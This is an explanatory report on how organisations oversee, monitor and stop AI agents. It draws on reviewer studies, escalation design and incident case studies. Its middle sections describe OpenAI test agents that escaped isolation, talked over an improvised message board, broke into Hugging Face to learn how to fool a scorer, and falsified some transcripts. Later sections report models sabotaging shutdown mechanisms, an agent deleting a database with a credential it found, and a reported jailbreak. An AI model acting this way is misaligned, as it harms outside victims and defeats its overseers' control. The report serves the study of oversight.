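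### Do reviewers become less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had become used to approving and were inspecting the code less.

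The agents may simply have written better code, since all four main agents were updated in that period. That would give reviewers more to approve and less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date. This counts against the explanation, because an update would affect new and experienced reviewers alike. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Declining scrutiny is therefore likely, but the study does not prove it.

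Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually damages people's ability to supervise them. Reviewers get less practice at the task itself and have to follow a long stream of machine output while trying to do their own work. The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, which holds that better automation leaves operators less prepared to take over when they have to. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour that reviewers should have stopped. Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

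### Green's critique

A rule that requires people to review an algorithm's decisions may do harm if they often miss errors. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do what these policies ask. Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems by giving governments a false sense of security. When a system harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

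For example, a benefits office might buy software that flags 1,000 claimants for fraud, 200 of them wrongly. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker reviews every flag. If the caseworkers correct 40 of the mistakes, 160 people still face a false accusation, which an official has now approved. The office also has less reason to ask whether it should be using the software, because it has already answered its critics by promising review.

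Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Few organisations could pass the first stage today, because most have not measured how many errors their reviewers catch.

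Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily and may sometimes be impossible, but they argue that its success depends on how it is designed. They want organisations to match overseers' skills to the task, show overseers how uncertain the system's outputs are, and give them enough time and clear duties. They also divide the work into layers. For instance, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, while a system designer looks across many patients for a decline in accuracy. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. However, they have only applied their framework to examples and have not tested whether it prevents harm.

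Another objection is that institutions also make mistakes. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt and the Ombudsman cleared it, because officials had kept important information from both. Public review might have exposed the income averaging, but only if the department had described it honestly. A review before adoption also cannot detect a fault that an update introduces a year later, so someone still has to examine the system's decisions.

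People may also want a human reviewer for reasons unrelated to error rates, such as accountability and preserving human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives, which Faas and colleagues point to. A customer whose claim the agent has refused may want to explain the circumstances to someone who can reverse the decision. This is a good reason to provide an appeal, but it doesn't mean that every approval click is a safeguard.

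Green's proposal suits governments better than private firms. A retailer has no electorate to approve its refund agent, and the nearest equivalent is its independent risk function, whose staff work for the same company. Lawmakers still rely on human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Green's first stage is worth adopting everywhere. An organisation should not count human review as a protection until it has tested its reviewers, and it should consider whether the system is acceptable without them.

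### Designing the reviewer's job

The experiments support giving people fewer cases and more time for each. Software should handle clear violations, such as a refund above the limit, because Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Clerks can then concentrate on cases that need judgement, such as contested refusals and reports of injury.

Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science supervised an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline grades. The retailer can help its clerks do the same by telling them which mistakes the agent has made before, starting with those involving parcels left at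 a neighbour's house.

The retailer can also change what the clerk sees before deciding. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The retailer could show the courier's record first, ask who signed for the parcel, and reveal the agent's recommendation only after the clerk has decided. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that a specific question is more likely to expose a hidden error than a general invitation to check. Reviewing cases this way takes longer, so the retailer should reserve it for consequential decisions.

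Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills. Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person check any long run of approvals. These are sensible precautions, but neither group tested them. Rotation may also bring in reviewers who don't know the agent's usual faults. The retailer could vary its clerks' work and keep them in practice by moving them between reviewing, auditing and deciding some claims without the agent.

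The retailer can use Anthropic's method to measure whether any of this works. Each month it could plant 50 faulty decisions among the real ones and use software to stop the planted ones from taking effect. If clerks catch 20, their estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. Managers should use the result to change the work, without punishing clerks for a missed test. They should plant both subtle and obvious errors.

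For the retailer with nine reviewers on duty, the redesign might cut referrals from 100 an hour to 36. Software would refuse clear violations and let small, reversible actions proceed, subject to later audit. At six minutes each, twice the original time, 36 cases need six reviewers. A seventh would cover busy periods, and the other two could audit 12 finished actions an hour, including some that nobody had referred. These figures are illustrative, and the retailer would have to use the planted errors to check that the extra time helps. If reviewers with six minutes per case still miss most of the errors in a type of decision, the retailer should stop the agent from making that type of decision before considering a tenth reviewer.

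## Monitoring systems and acting on warnings

Reviewers see only a small share of what an AI agent does, so an organisation depends on monitoring to find out about the rest. Suppose the retailer's software detects that refusals have risen since the supplier updated the refund agent's model. Several people may handle the warning before it reaches someone who can act on it, and it can stall with any of them.

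### From event to decision

At the retailer, Helen Marsh owns the refund agent, Ruth Cole is the risk manager and Daniel Price is the operations director. They might divide the work as follows.

| Step | Who does it | How delay arises |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The payment and complaints systems log every decision | The log omits refusals, or the agent can edit it |
| Alert | Software compares the log with thresholds that Marsh and Cole have set | The threshold is too high, or nobody thought to measure the figure |
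| Triage | The duty engineer works out what the alert means | Earlier false alarms make this one look routine |
| Escalation | The engineer calls Marsh, then Price if she does not answer | The engineer is unsure whether the problem justifies waking anyone |
| Containment | The engineer pauses the agent | The engineer waits for permission |
| Notification | Marsh tells the customers affected and the supplier | Managers want all the facts first |
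| Investigation | Cole's team finds the cause and looks for similar cases | The people who run the agent investigate themselves |
| Change in practice | Price changes the mandate, and auditors check the result | Staff lose interest once the agent is running again |

A lower alert threshold catches faults sooner but gives more false alarms. Suppose the agent decides 90 claims a day and normally refuses about ten, varying only by chance. After a faulty update, it wrongly refuses four more a day. An alert set at 16 refusals a day would give about 14 false alarms a year and take an average of three days to catch the fault, by which time 12 customers would have been wrongly refused. An alert set at 20 would give less than one false alarm a year but take an average of about 17 days, and 67 customers would be affected. Counting only refused claims that mention a neighbour would reveal this fault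 sooner, but the retailer would have to know in advance to count them.

The duty engineer also has to weigh an immediate problem, such as an angry manager or a halted service, against a harm that may never happen. The retailer can make this decision easier by specifying beforehand which alerts require a call to Marsh and which require pausing the service before calling anyone.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

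In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking problems from a test called ExploitGym and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some problems were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

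Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had received several warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team observed both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network, triggering a security alert | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
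| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal software service, which failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
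| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

Two groups of OpenAI staff found the message board, one in late May and the other on 27 June. By 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know it existed or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI knew in May that its models were reaching the internet, though only some employees knew, and not those who could have acted on the information.

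The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders had correctly identified the source of the activity. This may have reassured them, since security teams mostly look for intruders and the activity came from OpenAI's own test, in which it had asked agents to hack. It would have been better to ask whether the agents were still within the limits of the test. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident.

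OpenAI acted quickly on 5 July, putting a rebuilt version of the service online less than six hours after responders opened an incident. But it repaired the service without establishing why agents kept attacking it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on 8 July.

All three alerts came at weekends, when staff may have had fewer colleagues to consult. Stopping a single test on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack, because the research model mainly responsible had been learning in other training runs. A wider investigation in May or June would have had a better chance of preventing it. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". The second wording is fairer,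 since staff had seen agents break the rules of the test twice before the service failed.

### Detection and attribution

Hugging Face detected the break-in without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and says the company found and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. SecurityBrief UK reports that language models sorted important security signals from routine ones, and that the combination of signals exposed the intrusion.

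OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. That investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI system, so telling the victim helped OpenAI establish what had happened. A company that waits for a complete explanation before notifying anyone may miss evidence it needs to complete that explanation.

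Accounts of the delay differ mainly in their starting point. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. This is right if counted from the end of the break-in on 13 July, but nine days had passed since it began. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, an automated summary, dates the start of the campaign to 9 July. This is compatible with OpenAI's date of 11 July for the first break-in at Hugging Face itself, because by 9 July the agents were already using other outside systems that later served in the attack.

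The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's account is more specific and draws on about 1,300 transcripts, but METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it says were often unreliable.

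The agents also made small-scale falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 secrets kept on OpenAI's own systems. Among these were login details for the tool whose monitoring had set off the alert. An organisation should therefore copy its logs as they are created to a system that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter. The retailer's logs would contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the retailer would also have to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

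### OpenAI's new response rules

Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It used software to check many models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For the more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

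OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a new target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitors identifying concerning activity. If a critical security boundary appears to have been broken, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

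Staff would now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, but according to OpenAI's own documents, people make that decision for now. The company is still developing tools to end a test when nobody responds to an alert.

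OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, tell outsiders and approve a restart. This addresses the failure in May more directly than faster alerts do, because the team that saw the problem needed to know whom to tell.

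The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. A slower company might accept the extra computing and delays more easily than one racing to release a model, and both will tempt managers to classify less work as high-risk.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so the next incident may be harder to catch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also notes research showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its actual goals. A page would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently from those on duty on 27 June.

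The timetable suits slow incidents better than fast ones. Agents could keep acting for up to an hour between detection and a pause, on top of any time before detection. The agents in July sent more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, but their attack took days, so a pause after an hour could have prevented most of the harm. An organisation has to rely on permissions and delays set beforehand to protect against an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion.

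### What remains unexplained

OpenAI has explained what its agents did in far more detail than why its employees responded as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff on 27 June lacked information, lacked authority, or thought that stopping a test would be unwelcome. Each problem would need a different remedy. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents.

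The outside investigation could not fill this gap because METR's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) call the investigation's limits terrifying and list several chances that OpenAI missed. METR had unusual access, including six days on OpenAI's premises, but used it to study the agents.

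Later reporting points to commercial pressure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the incident to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The emails do not prove that the same pressure influenced the on-call staff in June, but they make it harder to attribute the failure to poor communication alone.

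### Internal use is a form of deployment

The model that drove the attack was never on sale. OpenAI built it for research, and only a small number of its staff used it. Control matters whenever a system can affect anything, and these agents had tools, credentials and a route to other companies' computers. The term "pre-deployment testing", often used for this stage, wrongly suggests that the risks to outsiders begin later. OpenAI was both the developer and, because it ran the model for its own work, the deployer.

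Internal use can be more dangerous than public release. OpenAI's customers get a version with added instructions and controls, and the company later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. Inside the company, the agents ran without those protections. Internal models may also be more capable than anything on the market, and outsiders exposed to them have no way of knowing it.

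Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test. If a model refuses every hacking problem, its developer learns little about how well it could hack. But the developer can let the model attempt the problems while keeping its network isolation, its independent logs and a person with the power to stop it. Monitoring need not change what the model is allowed to attempt. Strict isolation makes the test less realistic, but that is worth accepting for a model that may be able to break out.

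The law may treat internal models differently. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market. It might therefore not cover the model mainly responsible for the attack. Organisations cannot wait for that question to be settled, so the retailer's register of live agents should also include any experimental agent with access to real accounts.

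### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, but it handled another case much worse. In June, its models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. They did not reach individuals' medical records. Australian officials learned of the breaches almost three months later, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

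Some of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the breaches. The company accepts that it should also have told the government sooner once it knew, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Early notices are often wrong and can alarm people unnecessarily. A short message covering what the company has found, what it does not yet know and when it will write again would avoid most of these problems. The recipient can then check its own logs before deleting them.

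### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. People can only be sure that an event was a near miss after investigating it, which is a reason to investigate events that appear harmless. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May might have thought it was a near miss, but OpenAI later found that agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

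Research on high-reliability organisations offers a model for this. From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that did hazardous work with few serious accidents. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described the habits these organisations share. Staff treat small anomalies as possible signs of something worse, distrust simple explanations and watch front-line work closely. They prepare to recover from surprises, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. At OpenAI, this might have meant bringing the team from May into the discussion on 27 June.

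These studies cannot prove that the habits prevented accidents, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, since small failures combine before anyone understands them. Hundreds of agents sharing discoveries nearly fit that description. If Perrow is right, better vigilance will reduce accidents, but some systems will remain too dangerous to run.

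Aviation has the longest experience of sharing reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on it. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly. The system has uncovered many hazards, although nobody can say how much it contributed to the later fall in accidents.

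Hospitals have tested escalation more rigorously. In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, researchers randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce emergency teams or carry on as before. Staff were to call the team when a patient's vital signs crossed set limits. They called far more often in hospitals with the new teams, but the trial found no significant reduction in cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths. Staff often failed to call even when a patient met the criteria, which suggests that setting a threshold and providing a team to call may not be enough. Later reviews did find fewer cardiac arrests, but they relied mostly on weaker before-and-after comparisons.

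No comparable trial exists for AI agents, and some of these practices may not work well for them. A developer may replace its model within months, whereas airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one flight helps thousands of others. A detailed report on how agents escaped could also help attackers. Companies can leave out the method and still share what staff noticed, how long they took to respond and which safeguard failed.

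OpenAI has begun to disclose incidents more regularly. In September it reported six and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they occurred (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The rising count may reflect better detection, worse behaviour or both.

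Reporting also depends on whether employees feel safe. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring and wrote that the aftermath was making colleagues afraid to speak. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know the reasons may decide it is safer to keep concerns to themselves.

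The retailer can test its arrangements without waiting for an accident. Cole could trigger a realistic but harmless alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record when the engineer reads it, when Marsh answers the phone and when the agent stops. If Marsh sleeps through the call, the retailer will have found a weakness without any customer losing a refund.

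## Stopping, withdrawing and restarting a system

If Ruth Cole's 3 a.m. drill goes well, the duty engineer pauses the refund agent within minutes. The retailer still needs to know what happens to refunds already on their way to customers' banks, who handles complaints in the morning, and who may switch the agent back on. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that talk of a "kill switch" leaves out such questions because it assumes that stopping a system just requires the right device.

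According to Perez, stopping a system requires a technical means of interrupting it and somebody with the authority to use it. That person has to know what evidence would justify a stop, and there has to be a rule about whose knowledge counts. For example, a retailer that acts only on engineers' reports may ignore a clerk who has seen the same fault in ten customers' claims.

### From escalators to AI agents

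Perez, a law professor, identifies four types of stop and illustrates them with an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and an AI agent. The escalator is the simplest because everyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and pressing it usually makes people safer. Yet in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but the first shows that providing a button and letting anyone press it does not ensure that someone will.

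An abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in check. Trained operators have to shut it down in a set order, but the person who notices the danger may not be a trained operator. After a refinery fire in 2012, California addressed this by requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. Operators can also misread the evidence. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff blamed a familiar fault for a series of alarms, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

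Stopping one train can endanger the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stranded train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Between stations, the passenger alarm on a modern train usually alerts the driver without applying the brakes, because stopping in a tunnel could leave passengers in a smoke-filled carriage. In 2013, passengers on a London Underground train pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told them what to expect, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

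A stopped machine may also need attention to stay safe. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and shut down its locomotive, following railway instructions. The locomotive had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. Once it was off, the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

An AI agent can be hard to stop completely. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt one: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these. If the developer stops the model from producing output, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Interrupting the agent at any of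 these places also doesn't recall emails it has sent or reverse payments it has made.

Agents can also resist being stopped. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which, to finish a task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. The tests were artificial, and a benchmark built from ordinary situations found resistance in only about 16 per cent of cases. An agent may instead obey too readily. In *Agents of Chaos*, one shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

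Perez proposes solving both problems by putting the stop mechanism outside the model. To send an email, for example, a model only writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account sends the message. An engineer can revoke that access whatever the model writes. This works only if the engineer knows about every credential the agent holds, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used one it had found in an unrelated file.

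### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses run by a nonprofit. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents by what stopped the system or, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Perez resolved their disagreements through a procedure fixed in advance, judging some of the harder cases personally. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 for analysis.

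Perez records no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80 per cent), but does not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez records no stop. The 80 per cent is therefore the share of incidents in which nobody interrupted the harm, including some in which the organisation acted later.

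In the remaining 241 incidents, institutions did most of the stopping.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The largest group includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its Tay chatbot in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. Some classifications are debatable. For example, Robodebt counts as a court-ordered stop, although the government had already stopped using income averaging to raise debts when the court set one of those debts aside.

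Perez examined why nobody stopped the system in some incidents. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but the authority to stop the system was missing in 506 and the technology in 126. "Authority" here is mainly legal power. American courts, for example, used the COMPAS risk score in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and no institution had been set up to suspend it. In other cases, a company could have switched off its own system but nobody could make it do so. The 506 figure is therefore weak evidence about whether company employees had permission to act.

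The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own.

| Kind of system | Lacked authority | Lacked technology |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assisting a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

Physical harms show a similar reversal, with authority missing in 13 incidents and technology missing in 51. These results suggest that appointing the right people may not be enough to control AI agents. However, of the 30 agentic cases in which technology was missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so there is very little evidence about systems like the refund agent. Perez added this breakdown after the main analysis and had not predicted the result.

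People stopped agentic systems in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of agentic systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

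The two language models agreed on whether to include an incident 91 per cent of the time, on what had stopped the system 80 per cent of the time, and on whether a stop had been feasible only 60 per cent of the time. They could also agree on a wrong answer, as Perez found when he rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed five. The finding that most systems kept running is fairly robust, because the share that did so rises slightly, to 83 per cent, among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout.

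That figure still cannot be applied to AI systems in general. The database records things that went wrong, so it often misses systems that an engineer stopped before they hurt anyone. Its cases are also mostly recent and highly visible.

The split between authority and technology is weaker still, because it depends heavily on deepfakes and other fabricated media. Perez's rules automatically classify the harm such media cause on platforms as a gap in authority, on the grounds that platforms have no legal duty to take the material down. One could equally call it a gap in technology, because platforms also lack a reliable way to screen the material out. When Perez reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the share lacking authority fell from 80 to 68 per cent. But both language models had cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases, and counting all of those as gaps in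 technology would reduce the share to 41 per cent. That reclassification would be extreme, since takedown duties can work, but it means that the "mostly legal" result is partly due to the definition.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

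The order followed a warning from Amazon. Nolan (2026) recounts media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials on Thursday 11 June, after the company's researchers had used a series of prompts to make the model reveal restricted information about cyberattacks. Fears of unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also contributed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

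A formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that it came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

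Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) had been sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute and lost access at 9.59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message recommended a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could stop its models, but not selectively enough to carry out the order without also cutting off Americans, whom the government had not meant to exclude.

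The government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic disputed the evidence and the remedy in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and had uncovered minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that if this justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

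Anthropic later tested the technique against other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration. This is strong evidence that the reported bypass added little danger, though it comes from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the model. The government has disclosed no specific finding that contradicts it.

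The legal authority for the directive was also in doubt. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay for the Harvard Law Review questioned whether using a model on American servers counts as exporting it. War on the Rocks reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive.

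Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them.

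The new classifier flags more harmless programming requests than the old one, so the repair inconveniences ordinary users. Its 99 per cent success rate applies to one technique and does not show how well it would handle others. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the restart by saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. This explanation is too vague for another developer to use as a standard.

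Views on the order do not simply follow views on regulation. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, asked who may take a model offline and on what evidence, and concluded that the order had not improved safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought there had been no jailbreak, but still held that the White House needs the power to take a model offline for a good reason and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked.

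Mowshowitz has a point about timing, because on Friday afternoon Anthropic could not be certain the officials were wrong, and a voluntary weekend pause might have been less disruptive than the 19 days that followed. But a company cannot investigate a concern when it is given no details and a 90-minute deadline. A narrower remedy also seems to have been available, because Fable 5 already diverted many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The government could have asked Anthropic to widen that filter while both sides examined Amazon's report, which would have let other users keep working.

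### Stop authority inside an organisation

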